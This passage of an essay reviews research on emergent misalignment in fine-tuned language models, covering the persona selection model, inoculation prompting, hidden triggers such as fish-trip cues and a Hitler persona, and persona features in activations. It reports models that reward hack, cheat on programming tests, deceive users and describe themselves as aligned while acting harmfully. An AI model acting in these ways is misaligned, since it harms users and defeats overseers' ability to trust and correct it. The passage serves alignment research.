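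This gave them a narrow solution to compare with the general one. They call the general solution "more efficient" because it fits the training examples better for a given size of change to the parameters. The usual measure of that size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An optimiser that starts from the original model and takes small steps tends to find a solution that fits the examples well with a small change. They also call the general solution "more stable" because disturbing the learned change does less harm to its fit to the training examples. An optimiser is more likely to miss a solution that works only at one precise setting.

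These results explain the preference for broad misalignment without mentioning character, but psychology may still be needed. Broad misalignment is efficient only in a network that already contains something like general malice for fine-tuning to strengthen. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution affects the model's predictions of pre-training text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that it uses distinctions that matter throughout that text. A psychological account could explain where those distinctions came from, and efficiency could explain why fine-tuning uses them.

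The broad change in behaviour seems hard to avoid by adjusting the training process. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that both fitted the narrow data about as well and left the model better aligned on other subjects.

Soligo and colleagues calculated efficiency and stability after training both kinds of model, and they acknowledge that they have not tested whether such measures can predict a new result. They also did no experiments on pre-training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes one that varied how much of the pre-training data showed a misaligned way of doing the tasks. After narrow fine-tuning on an easy task, the amount made little difference to how widely the misalignment spread. On a harder task, the rate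 of misalignment elsewhere rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 times the rate on the trained task. Pre-training data can therefore affect how broadly a model generalises, but apparently does not always do so.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If narrow training simply made the Assistant a bad character, we might expect a similar character whatever the bad examples were about. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets: insecure code, and bad advice about money, medicine, extreme sports, security and law. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

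The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice gave harmful answers to between 87 and 93 per cent of the questions, and chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. The other three models chose the aligned description every time, even though the security model gave harmful answers to 97 per cent of the questions, the legal model to 92 per cent and the insecure-code model to 65 per cent. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas.

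A second test divided the models in the same way. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial-advice model picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model did so only 14 per cent of the time, although it picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless. Llama 3.1 70B showed a smaller difference between the datasets, in the same direction.

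An inverted persona could still be a single bad character, since a dishonest person also claims to be honest. Training a model to give novices insecure code without telling them could plausibly teach it to deceive. But subtly bad medical advice is deceitful too, and the model trained on it described itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues think some datasets may strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. They don't know which property of the data makes the difference.

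Their results also only partly match the observation that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, when GPT-4o models trained on insecure code rated their own alignment as low. The Qwen models with inverted personas rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04. So a model could rate itself as somewhat misaligned on a scale and still choose the description of an aligned model when given two options. The choice may also have depended on superficial features of the descriptions, though that would not easily explain the results of the second test.

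People often do harm and think well of themselves, so a model with an inverted persona, which acts harmfully but describes itself as good, resembles some people. A model with a coherent persona, which acts harmfully and describes itself as harmful, does too. Ordinary psychology doesn't predict that training on bad legal advice should produce the inverted persona and training on bad medical advice the coherent one. To predict this result, a forecaster would have needed to say in advance which datasets would make a model's description of itself differ from its behaviour.

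The kind of harm also varies. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, Δ for at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception accounted for most of the largest differences. The rate on Betley's questions still predicted total misbehaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A forecaster who expects "a bad character" may therefore predict roughly how much a model will misbehave without knowing whether it will lie to users, insult them or discriminate against them.

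## Training as evidence about a character

The forecast that bad training will produce "a bad character" is only rough. Marks and colleagues try to make such forecasts more precise with their persona selection model. In their account, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems from science fiction, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

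Marks and colleagues trace this idea to work in 2022 by Jacob Andreas and by a writer known as janus, and to later work by Evan Hubinger, Murray Shanahan, Steven Byrnes and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. They add a name for it, a survey of the evidence and the observer-based rule described earlier, which predicts that training the Assistant to give output y in reply to input x will make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

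Under this rule, training is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Before post-training, the language model has a probability distribution over the characters the Assistant might be. Each training example makes characters who would have given that answer more probable and the others less probable. After training there is still a distribution, so a later prompt can shift it. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent person, and they leave open whether something other than the Assistant also drives a model's behaviour.

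Training data can be evidence of how a character behaves without including examples of the behaviour. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no German answers. This looks more like an author consulting notes on a character than a person acquiring a habit, so it fits a forecast based on how observers interpret evidence better than one based on how people learn.

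### One insecure program

Suppose the Assistant might be honest, malicious or careless. In the training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the Assistant returns insecure code. Bayes' rule works as it did for the apples and pears, with characters in place of the shape and colour rules. The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real model.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the insecure code | Product | Probability after |
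|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 8% |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 42% |
| Careless | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 50% |

A single example makes the honest character unlikely. The careless character is then slightly more probable than the malicious one because it started with a higher probability. After a second example of the same kind, the malicious character is more probable, by 58 per cent to 42, because it writes such code more reliably.

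Now suppose the user asked for insecure code, and each of the three characters would comply with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the original probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02 by 0.9 gives 0.873, 0.009 and 0.018, and dividing these by their sum returns the original probabilities. The example gives the model no evidence about the Assistant's character, because all three characters were equally likely to comply.

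### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers who have to train a model on flawed examples can use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the flaw. The instruction cancels the evidence that the examples would otherwise give about the model's character, and developers leave it out when they use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

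Two groups tested the method independently in 2025 and agreed on the name "inoculation prompting". In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a case with no moral content. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

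Researchers trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The instruction's content matters. For the insecure-code data, a line saying that the model's code often has subtle errors worked, but a similar line that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Afterwards, "You are Bob" protected the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, while "You are Alice" protected it less well from learning to write in capitals. So an instruction can work through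 an association that the model learned only recently.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. Its loss on that word, −log p, falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The size of the gradient on the word's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

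This explanation doesn't mention character, and it fits the "malicious, evil" line better than Marks and colleagues' explanation, which is that writing insecure code on request is a sign of harmless obedience. The line doesn't request any code. It describes the Assistant as evil, and an onlooker who saw such an assistant do harm would hardly think better of it. Their account may still hold if, as in the school play, the model learns that the Assistant plays whatever part the prompt assigns, but then the evidence is more about role-play than honesty.

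*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour in small models, mostly with five or more training runs per condition.

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Instruction that asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding the answer | Cheating on tests | Write code that works only on the test shown |
| Restaurant reviews with high scores whenever they mention ambience | Scoring by topic | Reviews in the ambience category have higher scores |
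| Maths dialogues in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from an online forum | Abuse | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply |

The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setting and mostly preserved the useful skill. With two of four instructions, a model trained entirely on cheating programs wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the programming language C#, did much worse. So did telling the model that reviews in the food or shoe-size category had higher scores, when the reviews with higher scores were actually in the ambience category.

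Small changes in wording could also weaken the method. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. It is hard to see why that one word should change what an example implies about the Assistant's character.

Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best elicited a behaviour before training also tended to be the best at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The character account and the surprise account both predict this. If an honest Assistant would follow an instruction, the resulting answer is little evidence about its honesty and is also unsurprising. In the fifth case, none of the instructions made the base model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. This is hard to explain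 on either account, although the instructions may have raised the probability of cheating too slightly to show in the model's answers, or the model may have learned to follow instructions during training.

Inoculation also worked with the restaurant reviews, even though giving high scores to reviews that mention ambience doesn't reflect bad character. The method therefore depends little on character, so its success with insecure code fits the persona selection model but isn't special evidence for it.

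### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on fixed examples leaves out much of how companies train assistants. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The figures here come from the summary of the study in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

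Models that learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. Inoculation worked better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers told the model that hacking was acceptable, both when it produced its answers and when training adjusted its parameters, then tested it without that instruction. Anthropic began to use the method in training Claude.

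MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to allow hacking and fine-tuned a model on the result, but this did not prevent the misalignment. The surprise account easily explains this. An answer that a model writes under an instruction must be fairly probable to the model under that instruction, whereas an answer it wrote without permission may still be surprising after somebody adds the permission. The character account needs an extra assumption, perhaps that the old answers still read as if somebody breaking the rules wrote them.

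MacDiarmid and colleagues explain inoculation as interrupting an association between reward hacking and misalignment that the model learned in pre-training, which is close to a co-occurrence account. Dubiński and colleagues extend this explanation by suggesting that inoculation should work less well where the association is stronger. Their results fit that prediction, but the comparison spans different behaviours, measures and training methods, so the pattern is only suggestive.

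### A character or a trigger

A rival account is that the instruction merely becomes a trigger, like the prompt cue that switched misalignment on in the experiment. The rules "do as the user asks" and "be malicious whenever the prompt looks like this" would both lead to good behaviour when the instruction is absent. Testing the model on a prompt that resembles the instruction but asks for nothing bad would help tell them apart, because only the second rule would lead to malicious behaviour.

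Dubiński and colleagues ran this test on the control from the insecure-code experiment, in which users wanted flawed code for a good reason. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on that data seven times, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual unrelated questions. They then added a note to the same questions saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, that the answer would contain no intentional errors and that the purpose was legitimate. With the note, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3 per cent.

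So the referee who suspected that the educational requests were acting as a cue was partly right, at least about GPT-4.1. The cue worked only some of the time, but "do as the user asks" doesn't explain why it worked at all.

Inoculation prompts had similar effects. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" line, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back, which they called surprising.

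The most striking case used a dataset of 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a later question used that format, models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This nearly always prevented the persona from appearing when the instruction was absent, and they excluded one model in which it failed from the later tests. When the instruction was present, the other nine called themselves Hitler almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

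A child who had played a bully in a school play would not start bullying when told "Never be a bully". These models seem to have responded partly to the prompt's wording, not only to its meaning. But the result depends heavily on the instruction. A second inoculation prompt did better, and the persona returned only with wording very close to the original.

Other experiments put the two accounts in closer competition. Joseph Bejjani, whom Dubiński and colleagues cite, fine-tuned a small Llama model on risky financial advice. The instructions that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also triggered it most strongly, and the correlation was nearly perfect. Wichers and colleagues found less sign of this, as inoculation made only two of their six models more willing to misbehave on request.

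An instruction used during fine-tuning triggers less misalignment later if the model wrote the training answers itself while following that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues instructed models to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the wrong answers with the same instruction in place. When the test included the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Similar or opposite instructions had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

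Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact instruction fell from 18.4 per cent to 3.1 per cent when the answers included reasoning, such as a remark that the user wanted a wrong answer. But it also fell to 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning from such answers before training. Most of the improvement therefore came from something else about the answers, perhaps their format.

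Training can create a trigger for misaligned answers without any instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but its answers were misaligned 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time when a user wanted quick money in the maritime industry.

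Someone who found poison in every fish recipe might suspect the cook of a grudge against people who eat fish, or conclude that the cook was dangerous in general. Few would expect the cook to be harmless on land and malicious near the sea. The persona selection model is consistent with this result, since it allows the prompt to change the Assistant's persona. But predicting the result would have required giving a fair probability to a character whom people would find absurd.

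Neither account is enough alone. The behaviour that a trigger sets off extends beyond fish or code to harmful advice, extreme views and deception on many subjects, much like ordinary emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues therefore distinguish a change in the model's general tendencies from a change that appears only in certain contexts, and think that inoculation mainly prevents the first. "A malicious character" may describe what fine-tuning adds, while the details of the training prompts determine when it appears.

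This also complicates the comparison with people. In the 2024 replication of the dissonance experiment, stressing students' freedom to refuse made almost no difference to how far their views shifted. A forecaster relying on that result would have expected an excuse to do little to protect a model, but inoculation often removes nearly all the misalignment that ordinary tests detect. On those tests, models look more like onlookers who fully take into account that someone was following orders, which real readers of the pro-Castro essays did not do. When the prompt contains a cue, some of the same models resemble neither those ideal onlookers nor the real readers.

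### Birds of the nineteenth century

The model that counted 38 American states after training on archaic bird names comes from later work by Jan Betley and colleagues on odd forms of generalisation. Marks and colleagues explain this result the same way they explain emergent misalignment. A nineteenth-century writer is much more likely than a modern assistant to use these names, so training on them makes the Assistant more likely to be someone from that century.

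The likelihoods are easier to judge here than for insecure code. A few consistent examples can make a very unlikely character probable. Suppose a nineteenth-century writer starts with a probability of one in a million and is 100 times as likely as a modern assistant to use any given old name. After one name, the odds of the nineteenth-century writer are about 1 to 10,000. After three they are even, and after four they are 100 to 1 in favour of the nineteenth-century writer.

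They also describe a model trained to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When a prompt set the date as 1984, the year of the first film, the model behaved like the evil Terminator. A model that had only learned to be kind would not turn murderous because of a date. Someone could have predicted the change more easily from the plots of the films than from the psychology of moral character.

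Predictions based only on which things appear together in text fit both results equally well, since "1984" appears near descriptions of the evil Terminator just as old bird names appear near old facts. The persona selection model gives a simple description of why fine-tuning on one feature also produces the others, but we cannot tell from these cases whether the language model is reasoning about a person or about a kind of document.

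### Choosing the character afterwards

Once a result is known, a forecaster can nearly always find a character who fits it. If training on insecure code had left GPT-4o kind in every other respect, a forecaster could have said that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning amateurs. The persona selection model would then have seemed to predict that the Assistant would become an amateur.

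A critic raised this objection in an online discussion of the essay. Marks replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary mistakes. He estimated that in about one-sixth of them, the Assistant had given every user of a computer full access to a file without being asked. He also replied that the model only has to predict that malice becomes a more probable explanation than it was before training, not that it becomes the most probable one.

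Bayes' rule supports the second reply. The malicious character's probability changes by the factor

P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x)

where the numerator is the malicious character's chance of giving the answer and the denominator is the average chance over all the characters. In the table, this factor is 0.5 / 0.01197, or about 42. Suppose amateurs are much more common than villains, so that malice starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01 and honesty at 0.979. One example then leaves malice at about 7 per cent and carelessness at 80. Malice has still become much more probable, because a malicious character would write the code more often than the average one.

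But a developer needs to know how much misbehaviour to expect, and the two sets of invented priors give 7 per cent and 42 per cent after the same example. Different priors could also explain why some models barely changed after training on data that changed GPT-4o a great deal. Until somebody measures those priors before training, this explanation would fit almost any difference between models. The models that gave harmful advice but described themselves as aligned pose a similar problem, since anyone who has seen the results can explain them by supposing a malicious character who lies about himself.

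The objection is weaker against the bird names. A critic could make the opposite result look natural only by supposing that modern people who enjoy obsolete bird names outnumber the people who wrote books about birds in the nineteenth century. That may be true of the internet, but few forecasters would have assumed it in advance.

Marks also said that emergent misalignment was one of the findings that persuaded him to take personas seriously, and that the bird names then strengthened the case. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but because these results helped to produce it, they cannot count as successful predictions in the strict sense used here.

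Marks and colleagues make some predictions that could fail. For instance, a company may want its assistant to keep its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, confidential. It could train the assistant either to claim ignorance of the instructions or to say that it cannot reveal them. The first answer is a lie, so the persona selection model predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. A company could test this by training one copy of a model on each answer and comparing the copies on unrelated questions, but Marks and colleagues report no such test.

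### Where fine-tuning departs from Bayes' rule

In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning is conditioning, so the trained model would still predict text as the base model did, and training would change only its beliefs about who is writing. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong.

The arithmetic is one reason to agree. If each example counts as independent evidence, the table's numbers imply a probability of about 99 per cent that the character is malicious after only ten insecure programs. GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 and still answered most questions like a decent assistant. A defender of the hypothesis can add characters, such as one who is malicious only while coding or one who usually hides their malice. But several characters would then have to remain plausible after thousands of examples, and choosing them to make that happen is again fitting the hypothesis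 to the result.

Inoculation raises the same difficulty. If a malicious character has a 0.9 probability of complying with a request for bad code and the other characters have a 0.8 probability, one example raises the probability of malice only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. A hundred such examples would multiply the odds of malice by about 130,000. An exact Bayesian learner would therefore avoid inferring malice only if all the characters were almost equally likely to follow the instruction. Real models don't seem to need this, which suggests that training changes them less and less once the answers have become probable.

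An exact Bayesian would draw the same conclusions whatever the order of the examples, but order seems to matter a great deal in fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then tested it with a prompt that resembled the coding data. The misalignment rate was 22.3 per cent when insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture and 25.0 per cent when it made up 90 per cent. When they trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful answers, the rate with the same prompt was 0.41 per cent. The total amounts of data may have differed, so this is not a clean test of order. Still, the later examples appear to have overwritten much of what the model learned from the earlier ones.

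Marks and colleagues describe another departure. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the Assistant a simple dice problem, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's dislike of harmful tasks does not affect how a user's coin lands, so post-training had changed more than how the model represents the Assistant.

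They suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, including the lines it writes for other people. They also give a general reason to expect conditioning to be a roughly right description of training. Pre-training has already built flexible mechanisms for simulating people with different aims, and further training tends to adapt existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misalignment is a more efficient solution than narrow misalignment also supports this view. But training can reuse old mechanisms without updating them by Bayes' rule, so the worked example is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

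### Mistakes unlike any person's

AI assistants also make errors that no plausible character would make. Marks and colleagues mention models that can do advanced mathematics but state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscount the Rs in "strawberry". When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and changed its answer.

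They reply by distinguishing a character from its author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Either way, the author was just writing a character. That would not be true if, for example, the digits were a coded message to the reader. They think a model's odd arithmetic is like the first two cases. For the answer that reversed itself, they suggest that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, like an actor given contradictory directions. One idea was that the Assistant knows arithmetic, and the other was that it says no to questions that look like tricks.

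Strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests are harder to explain, because it is implausible that the model predicts a helpful assistant would become criminal on reading them. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to getting an author drunk. Researchers search for strings that make the reply begin with something like "Sure", and after that opening the most natural continuation is to comply.

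These replies are plausible and fit what we know about how such strings work. They also limit the persona selection model to predicting what the Assistant would try to do, since whether it succeeds depends on the language model's abilities. To use the persona selection model, a developer therefore has to know in advance which failures will come from a lack of ability. For example, models fine-tuned on the fact that Lincoln was better than Presley at chess learned it, but could only guess whether Presley was worse than Lincoln. A correct view of the Assistant's character would not have revealed that problem, because any honest character who knew the first fact would have answered the second question correctly.

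## Predictions from inside the network

Forecasts about the Assistant's character use only the training examples and an idea of who would have written them. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also look inside it. Some look for human traits, such as malice or sarcasm. Others assume nothing about character and measure how similarly the network represents two prompts, or how often a behaviour appears in one topic compared with another. If those measurements forecast well, developers may not need human psychology to make these predictions.

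### Splitting activations into features

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few parts, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here h is the list of activations and b is a constant list. Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list as long as h, and each f is a number measuring how active that feature is on this token. There are far more features than numbers in h, but training keeps nearly every f at zero for any one token.

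Suppose h has only three numbers and b is zero. One feature, with direction (1, 0, 2), is active in French text, and another, with direction (0, 3, 1), is active in recipes. A token in a French recipe might then have activations (1, 3, 3), the sum of the two directions. The autoencoder's training data has no labels for French or recipes, so researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. Some features have no obvious meaning.

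### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for features that could explain the resulting misalignment:

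1. They put 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They picked out the ten that most strongly made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting these reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
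4. They read the text that activated those ten most.

The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and is also active on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt a persona that ignores its rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one that is most active on long satirical passages of terrible advice.

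The features with the most influence concern villains and mockery, although fine-tuning on insecure code might have worked mainly through features for security flaws or careless mistakes. This is more informative than the existence of features that cause misbehaviour, since the search was for such features. The autoencoder learned these villain and mockery features from pre-training data, so they also support the persona selection model's claim that fine-tuning elicits characters the model already knows.

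An onlooker would infer slightly different characters, though. Someone who earnestly gives slightly wrong medical advice sounds like a quack or a careless doctor, not a stock villain. But in writing, terrible advice is often a joke or a line of dialogue, so the features fit a forecast based on what occurs together in text at least as well as one based on what an observer would infer. The details support this. Obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement.

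The toxic persona feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in testing. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model passed the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. However, a developer has to fine-tune a model before the feature can give this warning.

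The misalignment was also easy to undo. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed it from a model trained on 6,000 insecure ones, and correct health advice worked almost as well. A person who had seen thousands of hidden security holes would be unlikely to feel reassured after so few good examples.

### Traits as directions

Researchers can also start from a trait and look for its direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method, persona vectors, in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. Researchers use it to obtain one set of answers that show the trait and another set that don't, and then calculate

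v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding v to a model's activations strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and measuring how far the activations have moved along v shows whether training has changed the trait. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and found that they could combine them. These results show that models represent the traits people talk about, but not that training usually changes models along these vectors, because the researchers choose which traits to look for.

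In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They chose the roles but derived the directions from the data. In all three models, the direction along which the roles varied most ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers, with the ordinary Assistant near the professional end. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles.

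The further a model had moved along this axis from the Assistant in one reply, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). However, "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant. The axis is therefore a better measure of how far the model has moved from its usual character than of which character has replaced it.

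Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical main directions in the base version of one model, which suggests that these directions come from pre-training. This evidence is limited because the base model was processing answers that the finished assistant had written, and any good text predictor might separate a bard's answers from an analyst's. Stronger evidence comes from a steering experiment, in which pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often as a therapist or consultant would, and less often with a religious purpose.

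### Villains on the web

If these traits come from pre-training, it should be possible to find the kind of text behind them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such text using four open models. They fine-tuned each on harmful medical, legal and security advice and found the features that became more or less active. They then picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of what activates them.

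About a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment when the researchers steered with them. Steering with one made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment, and how much a feature had changed did not predict its effect. In this experiment, a person's interpretation of a feature was a better guide to its effect than the size of the change.

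The researchers next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and mocking opinion pieces. The four models' training data is secret, so the million documents are only a proxy for it. Nobody has removed such documents from pre-training to see whether the features disappear.

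Fine-tuning on the documents gave the most interesting result. For three of the features, a language model wrote a question that each document might answer. GPT-4o-mini then tidied the document for one version of the data, keeping its content and tone, and for the other used it only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. With the new questions and answers, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 per cent, and fewer than 10 per cent of its answers were incoherent. Answers inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0 per cent, so the villainous content mattered too.

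Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of the Assistant. The model would learn a villain's persona in pre-training, and fine-tuning would then provide evidence that the Assistant is a villain. This makes sense from an onlooker's position. We wouldn't think a librarian was a murderer because he handed us a murderer's memoirs, but we would worry if he answered our questions in the same spirit.

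Other explanations are possible. GPT-4o-mini may have written answers that were more plainly harmful than the documents, or models may learn more easily from text that another model wrote. Both versions paired a question with an answer, so the presence of a question can't explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the structure of the answers or their phrasing was responsible. Testing human-written answers to the same questions would help show which it was.

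Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions from public software and wrong solutions to maths problems, all written by people. As long as the model remained coherent, fewer than 1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. An onlooker could explain this, since most programmers who publish a security hole do so by accident. But someone who knew only that human-written data had little effect would have predicted the same result.

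### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that the talk of evil personas is misleading. They argue that fine-tuning spreads harmful behaviour to prompts that resemble the training data, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning show which prompts those are. To calculate the resemblance, they record the activations in a middle layer at the last token of every training prompt and average them. This average is called the centroid. They do the same for a test prompt and calculate

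distance = 1 − (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

where a is the test prompt's activations and c is the centroid. The product a · c multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and |a| is the norm of a, or its length. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each prompt's activation has only two numbers, and the training prompts have activations (5, 2) and (3, 4). Their centroid c is (4, 3), and its length |c| is 5. The table compares two test prompts with this centroid.

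| Test prompt | a · c | \|a\| | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 5) | 48 + 15 = 63 | 13 | 1 − 63/65 ≈ 0.03 |
| (0, 5) | 0 + 15 = 15 | 5 | 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 |

The forecast is that the fine-tuned model will give a more harmful answer to the prompt at 0.03 than to the one at 0.40.

Li and colleagues tested this with 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. They used 822 prompts from real users that could have a harmful answer, and another language model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average scores. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score fell from every group to the next. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts had not simply been more dangerous from the start.

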